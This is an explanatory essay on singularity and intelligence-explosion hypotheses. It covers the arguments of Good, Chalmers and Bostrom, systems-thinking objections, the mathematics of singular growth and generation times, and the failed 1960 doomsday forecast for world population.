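# Singularity Hypotheses and the Systems-Thinking Case Against Them

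## What do singularity hypotheses claim?

A singularity hypothesis is any claim that technological progress, usually through artificial intelligence (AI), will at some point become so fast that ordinary forecasting fails. The best-known version predicts an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then help design still better ones.

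The idea of a singularity is older than the AI industry. The philosopher David Chalmers recounts in *The Singularity* (2010) that in 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described a conversation with John von Neumann about technology "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge spread the term, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the argument explicit premises and a formula. Its critics come largely from cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), complexity science and economics. Many of them object that it treats AI as a closed system, separate from the world that supplies it and reacts to it.

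### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once people have a machine good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" will "clearly occur". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that later authors quote. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
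2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often omit.

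The first three steps are hard to fault. Chalmers fills in the detail by arguing that if people built the machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design a machine better than itself. But that yields only one improvement, not an explosion. Suppose each machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the predecessor improved on the one before. Every machine is then better than its designer, but the total improvement never exceeds twice the first step. To reach an explosion, Good also needs the improvements not to dwindle, and he needs the money, materials and building time for each new machine to be available when its designer needs them. He writes "unquestionably" instead of stating these premises.

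Three years earlier, Good (1962) had been more open about this. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, at many times the expense, and guessed that a small percentage more would buy "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He wrote "unquestionably" only at that stage, so in 1962 the word depended on guesses about cost that he had stated.

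### Three claims under one name

Vinge accepted Good's runaway and concluded that it would limit what people can predict. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that attain it themselves, large networks that attain it together with their users, interfaces that bind people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Whatever the route, he argued, the new minds would drive progress faster than people can and would create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. He described the singularity as a point at which "our models must be discarded". Good had already hinted at this limit on prediction when he wrote of later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

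Vinge also described what would happen if he were wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed for faster hardware. The result would be some very powerful machines but no runaway progress.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that every evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because each stage supplies the methods for the next. This acceleration does not need a superhuman machine to begin. Success also attracts resources, so the growth rate itself grows. When one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limits, a new one replaces it and the acceleration continues. His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On his figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between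 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and calculated from this that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. For Kurzweil, the singularity is the nearly vertical part of the curve of technical progress. Growth rates stay finite throughout, and he thinks people can already say meaningful things about what comes afterwards.

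Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that the modest forms of these three claims support one another while the strong forms conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the technology of 2099. This assumes that superhuman minds will keep to a timetable set by human engineers, which an intelligence explosion would overturn. It also assumes that people can foresee what such minds will do, which Vinge's horizon rules out. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the others. A century of falling computing costs supports Kurzweil's law, but it hardly bears on whether a machine that designs machines would set off a runaway loop. Most of the systems-thinking criticism concerns that loop.

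### When does one improvement lead to the next?

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that sceptics would have to say which part they reject. He uses three labels. "AI" means a machine that matches the average person or better, "AI+" one that outdoes the cleverest person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, one that stands as far above the cleverest person as that person stands above a mouse. His premises, in paraphrase, are these:

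1. People will build AI before long, by which he means within centuries.
2. After AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. After AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", a qualification that matters a good deal and comes up again below.

Chalmers argues for the first premise on the grounds that the brain is a machine, which engineers could eventually simulate. He also argues that blind evolution has already produced human intelligence, so deliberate design should produce it faster. For the second premise, he expects people to reach AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve. Machine learning probably qualifies, but brain simulation alone does not, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

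The third premise covers the step that Good asserted with "unquestionably", but it comes with a condition that Good left out. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that a gain in intelligence brings at least a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can build a machine δ times as capable as themselves, where δ is greater than one. If the thesis is true, that machine can build another δ times as capable as itself, and after n generations capability has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent each time, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A gain of 10 per cent might lead to one of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, and the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

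Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still leans towards the thesis. He observes that, among people, fairly small differences in design ability seem to separate those who produce a computer from those who produce nothing important. This comparison provides little evidence about machines many generations later. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers called the thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

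The reply also includes a parody from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. It defines a superteacher as someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests two ways this argument might fail. The capacity of pupils' brains may bring diminishing returns, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not train teachers who are 10 per cent better. Designing AI may well differ from teaching in both respects, but someone has to show that it does, because the two arguments have the same form.

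A singularity hypothesis can be based on any ability that helps produce more of itself, such as programming, as long as the abilities people care about, such as doing science, improve along with it. It doesn't need to treat intelligence as a single quantity.

Timing needs a separate argument, and Chalmers bases his on computing speed. He quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation. If computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers run on the computers, then successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinitely many doublings. Growth could still be very fast, but it can take different mathematical forms, and not all of them should be called an explosion.

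Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include war or another disaster, a lack of interest, a legal ban and a shortage of resources. He keeps the definition narrow because his conclusion would be nearly empty if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, since people or the AI+ systems themselves might choose not to build successors. Resource shortages worry him less. He notes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of resources such as energy, but he judges that foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+.

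In a footnote to the 2010 paper, Chalmers concedes that a resource limit could count either as a circumstance that blocks an ability or as a sign that the ability was never present, and adds that the choice will not matter much. It matters a great deal for the systems-thinking critique. If a machine cannot produce a better successor without more chips and more experiments, then a shortage of chips limits what the machine can design in the first place, rather than interrupting the process from outside, and so counts against the proportionality thesis.

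### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the same problem as a ratio. As *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. The higher it is, the less a given amount of effort improves the system. The guide rightly treats the formula as true by definition, because recalcitrance can be measured only by how little improvement effort produces. Bostrom's forecast depends entirely on what he expects of the two terms.

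He expects optimisation power to rise in two stages, first when AI reaches human level and attracts interest and investment, and later at "crossover", the point beyond which a system's improvement results mainly from its own work. The guide uses Google to illustrate how far off crossover can be. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend half a per cent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is real feedback but far too weak to matter.

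Recalcitrance varies with the route. Better public health and diet improve human minds with steeply diminishing returns. Organisations are hard to improve; despite vast effort, the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. For AI, Bostrom sees several ways in which recalcitrance might be low: a project could buy more hardware, a machine could read the whole internet, or one last insight could make everything else work. He concludes that going from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, although he does not rule out decades or centuries. One commenter on the guide objected that cheap hardware and unread text are one-off gains, which developers would probably have used up before reaching human level. Later practice supports the objection, since developers now train language models on much of the public internet from the start.

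Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out how much depends on the bottom half of the fraction. Write I for intelligence, and let optimisation power be αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β that of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. Now let recalcitrance also increase in a straight line with intelligence, as cI + d. The rate of improvement then approaches the fixed value α/c, and intelligence grows only in a straight line, although the system is working on itself as hard as before. Benthall's reason for expecting such an increase is that a system finds the easy improvements first.

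Benthall also writes that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. This is too strong, since Bostrom describes diminishing returns for several routes, including, eventually, simulated brains. Bostrom's argument does require that recalcitrance not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. The guide lists this among the argument's steps but cites no page of the book for it, though it cites pages for the claims about rising effort. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom and Chalmers both rely on scientifically implausible growth assumptions.

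### The vocabulary of feedback and systems

The critics use terms from engineering and economics. In reinforcing feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. In damping feedback, which engineers usually call balancing feedback, a change causes effects that oppose it. IEEE's reference page *System Dynamics* gives an example of each: a growing population has more births and so grows further, while a thermostat turns on the heating when a room cools. Good's loop is reinforcing. Many real systems contain both kinds, and the balance between them shifts. RealKM's *Systems & complexity* (2025) describes the resulting S-shaped curve, in which growth is exponential at first and then flattens as the damping loops take over near some limit.

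A stock is an amount that has accumulated, and a flow is the rate at which it changes. Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, used the example of a bathtub, in which the water in the tub is a stock and the water running in or out is a flow. The world's AI chips are a stock, and each year's factory output is a flow into it. If the factories double their output, the number of chips still takes a long time to double.

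That lag is one case of delay, the time between a cause and its effect. Nonprofit Quarterly's *places to intervene in a system*, an essay by the systems analyst Donella Meadows, gives another bathtub example, in which the tub is on the fourth floor and the water heater is in the basement. The bather turns the hot tap, feels cold water, turns it further, and later gets scalded. In AI, delays differ greatly between loops. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes loops through software, chip technology and chip production. The main delay in the software loop is training a new model, while the chip production loop has to wait for new factories. The time a loop takes to get from an AI system to its improved successor is the generation time.

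Whether a system is open or closed depends on what the analyst leaves out. A compound interest table treats a savings account as closed, because only the interest earned on the balance changes the balance. A real account is open in at least three ways. Wages add to it from outside, the bank's ability to lend the money profitably limits what it can earn, and the government may respond to a large balance by taxing it. Different critics of the explosion argument have objected that it ignores outside supplies, outside limits or outside reactions, which are separate complaints.

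A bottleneck is an input so scarce and hard to replace that adding other inputs achieves little. A restaurant with one oven will not roast many more chickens by hiring a second cook. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is high for butter and margarine and almost zero for left and right shoes. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output more and more as the others grow.

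Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. If drivers buy 0.3 per cent less petrol when the price rises by 1 per cent, the elasticity is −0.3. In these terms, Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that the elasticity of design ability with respect to intelligence is at least one. His series in which each gain is half the one before corresponds to an elasticity of about one half.

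### The premises an explosion needs

Together, the arguments of Good, Chalmers and Bostrom depend on a fairly short chain of premises:

1. AI systems become able to do most of the work of improving AI.
2. People, or the AI systems themselves, put that ability to use, and nobody stops them.
3. Improvements do not become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them, or else generation times shrink fast enough to make up for smaller steps.
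4. Whatever the loop cannot produce for itself, such as chips, electricity, fresh data and the results of physical experiments, grows quickly enough, or AI finds substitutes for it.
5. Progress in designing AI carries over to the abilities that change the world outside the laboratory.

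## What pattern of growth would count as an explosion?

Even if AI systems help to build better ones and each gain feeds the next, capability could follow very different curves, from steady exponential growth, like compound interest in a savings account, to growth that reaches infinity on a definite date. Whether a curve counts as an "explosion" depends partly on its mathematics and partly on what it measures.

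### The growth law

Most modellers start from a single equation. Write A for capability and let it grow at the rate

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here k sets the pace and r sets the strength of the feedback. If r is 2, a system that becomes 1 per cent more capable improves about 2 per cent faster. If r is 0, its capability does not affect the pace. Benthall's two versions of Bostrom's ratio correspond roughly to r = 1, where recalcitrance stays constant, and r = 0, where it rises in proportion to intelligence. The true value of r depends on whether discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them, but the growth curve for any value is easy to calculate.

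Start with A and k both equal to 1, and let time run from 0 to 1.

- With r = 0.5, A = (1 + t/2)², which comes to 2.25 at time 1.
- With r = 1, A = eᵗ, which is ordinary exponential growth and comes to 2.72.
- With r = 2, A = 1/(1 − t), which passes every finite number before time 1.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
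| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The three curves stay close together for the first half of the period. They differ in how long each doubling takes, which is 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last. When r is 1, they all take the same time. When r is 2, each takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Growth is called singular when its mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date.

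Any exponent above 1 produces infinite capability in a finite time. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that with the same starting values an exponent of 1 + 1/n puts the infinity at time n. An exponent of 2 gives time 1, an exponent of 1.1 gives time 10, and an exponent of 1.01 gives time 100. The date gets later as the exponent approaches 1, but it stays finite for any exponent above 1. Long before that date, the difference between an exponent slightly above 1 and an exponent of exactly 1 matters much less. At time 10, capability has reached about 38,000 with an exponent of 1.01 and about 22,000 with an exponent of exactly 1.

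Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, applied the law to AI research that needs no human labour. They took an exponent of 1.39 from estimates for three subfields of AI. (Their symbol r is a different quantity, a ratio of two economic parameters that happens to have almost the same value.) They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. Each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's rate takes about five weeks.

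Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that, with the same exponent and first doubling, the gain becomes infinite after 19 months. That is about two months after the model reaches a 512-fold gain. Chan and colleagues reject this final rise to infinity because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They define an intelligence explosion as years of advances compressed into months or less, which doesn't require infinite growth.

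Some economists have gone further and ruled out exponents above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, thinks this excludes too much. A model can fit well for a while and then stop applying, much as Newton's theory of gravity has infinities that mark its limits. World population fitted a curve that reaches infinity in finite time until about 1970, then diverged from it. Sandberg found few if any authors who consider literally infinite progress plausible. Most treat the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out will take over before the model reaches it.

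### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With the standard law, any growth faster than exponential is singular. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is a side effect of using a power of A. He lets the rate of improvement be any function of capability, f(A), as long as it stays above zero. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up all the gains gives the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

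t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. When f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1, which matches the table. When f(A) is A, the total is infinite, so growth is exponential and never reaches infinity.

Now let f(A) be A log A, using the natural logarithm. The growth rate, f(A)/A, is log A, which keeps rising, so capability eventually overtakes every exponential. But capability is still finite at every time, because the logarithm of A grows at a rate equal to its own size. The logarithm therefore grows exponentially, and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2, capability is about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3 and 27 quadrillion at time 4.

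A rule like this could arise if each researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because people benefit a little from one another's work. Total output would then grow as the number of researchers times the logarithm of that number. Kurzweil made a similar argument about the users of a network. Although he is associated with the word "singularity", he thought a mathematical infinity unlikely.

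The rule is very close to one that produces infinite growth in finite time. Moravec found that squaring the logarithmic factor in an almost identical equation brought the infinity back. Ord concedes that growth of this intermediate kind would be little more than an interesting footnote if the feedback loop were continuous, but he gives it more weight because real loops take time.

### Why the length of the loop matters

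A differential equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately starts to produce the next, but AI developers have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help with its successor. Ord compares this delayed feedback with a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for most listeners to notice. In AI, the steps may last months or years.

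If the same rule, f(A) = A², is applied once per generation, so that each generation adds A² to A, capability starting from 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. That is much faster than exponential growth. But if each generation takes a year, only finitely many generations come before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, whatever the rule for the gains.

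The only way round this is for the generation time to shrink. Ord proves that a loop made of discrete steps has singular growth if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time.
2. The gains add up without limit.

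Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on pass the first test because they add up to 1. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail because their total has no limit. The second test is easier to pass, since equal gains in every generation are enough, and even gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on will pass. Growth that becomes infinite in a finite time therefore depends almost entirely on quicker generations rather than bigger gains.

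The theorem classifies growth by what happens in the limit, which can be a poor guide to what happens soon. Ord gives two examples that show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, which is not singular, the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, which is singular, the nth generation takes very slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. If both processes start with A at 1, four generations take just over two units of time in each case, by which point A is about 3.1 in the singular process and a number with 620 digits in the non-singular one.

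Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. They keep the continuous equation but make research effort depend on the AI available a fixed time earlier, to allow for deployment. Any fixed delay removes the infinity. With a three-month delay and the figures from Chan and colleagues, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Doubling a logarithm squares the number, so a hundredfold gain becomes a ten-thousandfold gain 6.4 months later, and a hundred-millionfold gain 6.4 months after that.

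Their proof assumes that all the feedback passes through the delay, so it doesn't cover a system with a second, instantaneous channel. Some feedback loops in AI are very short. For example, an AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Ord doubts on engineering grounds that loops like this could cause runaway growth by themselves, because they improve only a small part of what makes a system good at research and would soon use up the gains available there.

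### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

The clearest example of the theorem is a calculation that Chalmers quoted from Yudkowsky and that Ord credits to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning. Successive doublings of computing speed take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after 4 years.

Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings are unaffected. The fifth, which would have taken about six weeks, takes three months and ends in year 4, bringing the total gain to 32-fold. Four more doublings in year 5 raise the total to 512-fold.

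| Year | A doubling every two years throughout | Each doubling takes half as long | Same, but never under three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |

With the floor, growth no longer becomes infinite, but almost anyone would still call it explosive. By year 10 the gain is more than 500 million-fold, compared with 32-fold at the original pace. Three months is a reasonable floor to try, since Chan and colleagues note that a training run for a leading model can take that long or longer. Developers can shorten the loop by training more efficiently or by improving an existing model after its main training run, but it is unclear how far either method can go.

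In this example every generation doubles the speed, so the doubling time equals the generation time, but the two can differ. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, each generation lasts equally long while the doubling time falls towards zero. A minimum generation time alone would therefore still allow faster growth than the last column of the table shows.

The series of halvings is a simplification. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses two linked equations. In one, the research community grows as money buys artificial computer scientists. In the other, the computing power that a dollar buys improves at a rate proportional to the size of that community. Solomonoff set the constants so that human researchers alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. In the fastest of his three cases, one year's spending at starting prices buys as much research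 capacity as all human computer scientists provide, and the model reaches infinity in under five years. With a tenth of the spending, the level he used for his own forecast, it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback between the two equations.

Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He still expected at least a hundredfold gain within 11 years, provided engineers kept finding radically new technologies to make computing cheaper.

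Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tried to weaken the feedback and found the infinity surprisingly hard to remove. He first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, then decided this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. So he let computing power rise only in proportion to knowledge, which gave exponential growth. But if better knowledge also leads people to build proportionally more computers, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and the infinity returns. None of these equations sets a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback.

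### Ceilings and phases

Growth can be limited by a maximum level of capability as well as by a minimum generation time. Ord describes several possible ceilings, some much higher than others. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unbalanced game and could not predict every chaotic system. Physical resources may also limit intelligence, though the Sun is only one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy. Among the lower ceilings, the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. The training data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills, or the process may stall because of a weakness in the AI that started it.

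The limits of chips and neural networks apply only to those methods, and on Kurzweil's account a new method would take over when they were reached. Physical limits are firmer but may be very distant. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) expects physics to rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But he adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would come reasonably close to a singularity.

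The height of the ceiling affects how powerful the final systems are much more than it affects the timing. In the example with the three-month floor, capability reaches a thousand times its starting level after about five and a quarter years and a million times after seven and three quarters, if we ignore any slowdown near the top. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold therefore prolongs the climb by only two and a half years.

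Ord thinks it quite plausible that an explosion would meet the two kinds of limit one after the other:

- **Phase 0:** People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
- **Phase 2:** Generation times reach their floor. If each generation still improves capability by the same proportion, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
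- **Phase 3:** Capability nears a ceiling and the curve flattens.

Overall, this is an S-shaped curve with an unusually steep middle. A critic who predicts that growth will level off and an advocate who predicts an explosion could both be right about it. They need to settle how long the middle phases last and how much capability rises during them.

An explosion also doesn't require growth to change its mathematical form. If AI made research ten times as fast, the curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord considers that speed dangerous in itself. However, in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the "probably".

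### What is the curve a curve of?

The equations treat A as a number, but there is no agreed way to assign numbers to intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the apparent pattern of growth. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. It is therefore equally correct to say that the programs have improved exponentially, as measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

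Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Singular growth depends less on this choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. The same holds for any two measures that can only become unlimited together.

Whether growth has a singularity can depend on the measure. Suppose an AI system fails once in 10 tasks, then once in 100, then once in 1,000. If it eventually becomes perfectly reliable, the average number of tasks between failures goes to infinity, while the success rate only reaches 100 per cent. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, an infinity produced by the choice of scale. He gives a similar warning about the time horizon published by the AI evaluation group METR, which tracks how long people take to do the tasks that AI systems can complete. A system with an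 infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work, but it could still be bad at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

Many recent models measure efficiency instead, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. This is easier to define, but Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He treats it as a kind of lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer. The bound holds only for work that more labour can do, and a million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would. Chan and colleagues, whose model has this problem, call it frustratingly unclear how A should weigh efficiency against new abilities. Hutter similarly distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly,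 from an intelligence explosion. He asks whether the inhabitants of a simulated society would notice anything if everything in it sped up equally.

Growth can look explosive without accelerating. Sandberg describes a machine whose intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level. People pay little attention while it is far below them, then are surprised when it quickly crosses the narrow range between an ordinary person and a genius.

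Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion avoids much of this trouble because it measures progress by how many years it would have taken at the former pace. If AI achieves in one year what would otherwise have taken ten, that remains true on an Elo scale, a logarithmic scale or any other scale that ranks the systems in the same order. The difficulty is instead in estimating how fast progress would have been without the feedback.

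### Could an observer recognise an explosion in time?

Growth rates can keep rising without producing a singularity. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern continues, Ord notes, capability follows roughly e to the power 0.05t², with t in months. It never reaches infinity, but it grows more than a thousandfold in the first year. No finite stretch of data can show whether growth is singular, because both the blow-up condition and the Zeno condition depend on what happens later. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times as well as their progress.

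Small errors in the exponent also produce large errors in the date. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a range of values that matches one published estimate. About a quarter of the range gives no explosion. In the rest, the median time to reach infinity is about 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it exceeds five years and a 7 per cent chance that it exceeds ten. The average time is infinite because the date moves back without limit as the exponent falls towards 1, as in Moravec's formula. Li and colleagues do not present these numbers as a forecast.

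Telling acceleration from steady exponential growth is a more modest task. They calculate how long it would take an ideal observer who already knows the starting pace and exactly what acceleration to look for. If each step of progress doubles capability and the exponent is 1.39, their formula implies that the observer needs eight or nine steps to limit the risk of error to 5 per cent. By then, only about a tenth of the expected time until capability becomes infinite remains. Smaller and more frequent steps would give the observer more data and an earlier warning.

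## How have past forecasts of runaway growth, and of limits to it, turned out?

World population is the best-documented case of growth that seemed to be heading for infinity. In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, the cybernetics researcher Heinz von Foerster and his students Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

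### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They can cooperate so closely that humanity becomes, in effect, a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population may play that game better. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population. They fitted the resulting formula to 24 estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958:

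N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is very close to 1, the formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left, so the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. In the growth law dA/dt = kAʳ, this corresponds to an r of just over 2.

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke.

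Von Foerster and colleagues also wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) casts doubt on the first two claims. Yakovenko refitted the data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that the steep curve applies only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700, population followed a slower curve that would have become infinite in 3130. Someone who extrapolated that curve in 1700, even with modern estimates of past population, would have missed von Foerster's date by about 1,100 years. Population growth then became about four times as fast, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The first big error from extrapolating the curve would therefore have been to underestimate growth.

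The table compares the 1960 formula with population figures up to 1990 from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and with Yakovenko's figure for 2023. Each growth rate is the yearly average for the decade starting in the year shown.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.60% | 2.02% |
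| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.91% | 1.86% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.38% | 1.81% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | – | – |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 | – | – |

Accounts differ on when population left the curve. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, dates the departure to 1960, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates it to the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), puts it around 1993. Separating the growth rate from the population level resolves much of the disagreement. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and fell below the formula's rate in the 1970s, but population was already above the curve by then and stayed there for about another two decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the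 curve in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date.

On 13 November 2026, world population was a little over 8 billion. Leo Magazine's *The Bomb That Never Went Off* puts it at roughly 8.3 billion. If that is right, population has also outgrown Yakovenko's forecast, which has it peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falling to 5.82 billion by 2062. Yakovenko obtained that peak by adding a term to the formula to keep population finite, and the forecast seems to have failed within about a year of publication.

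Cohen says the 1960 forecast failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation makes no such allowance, but the paper did consider lower birth rates. It ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one proposal. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, MacEachern reports, though no world authority brought this about.

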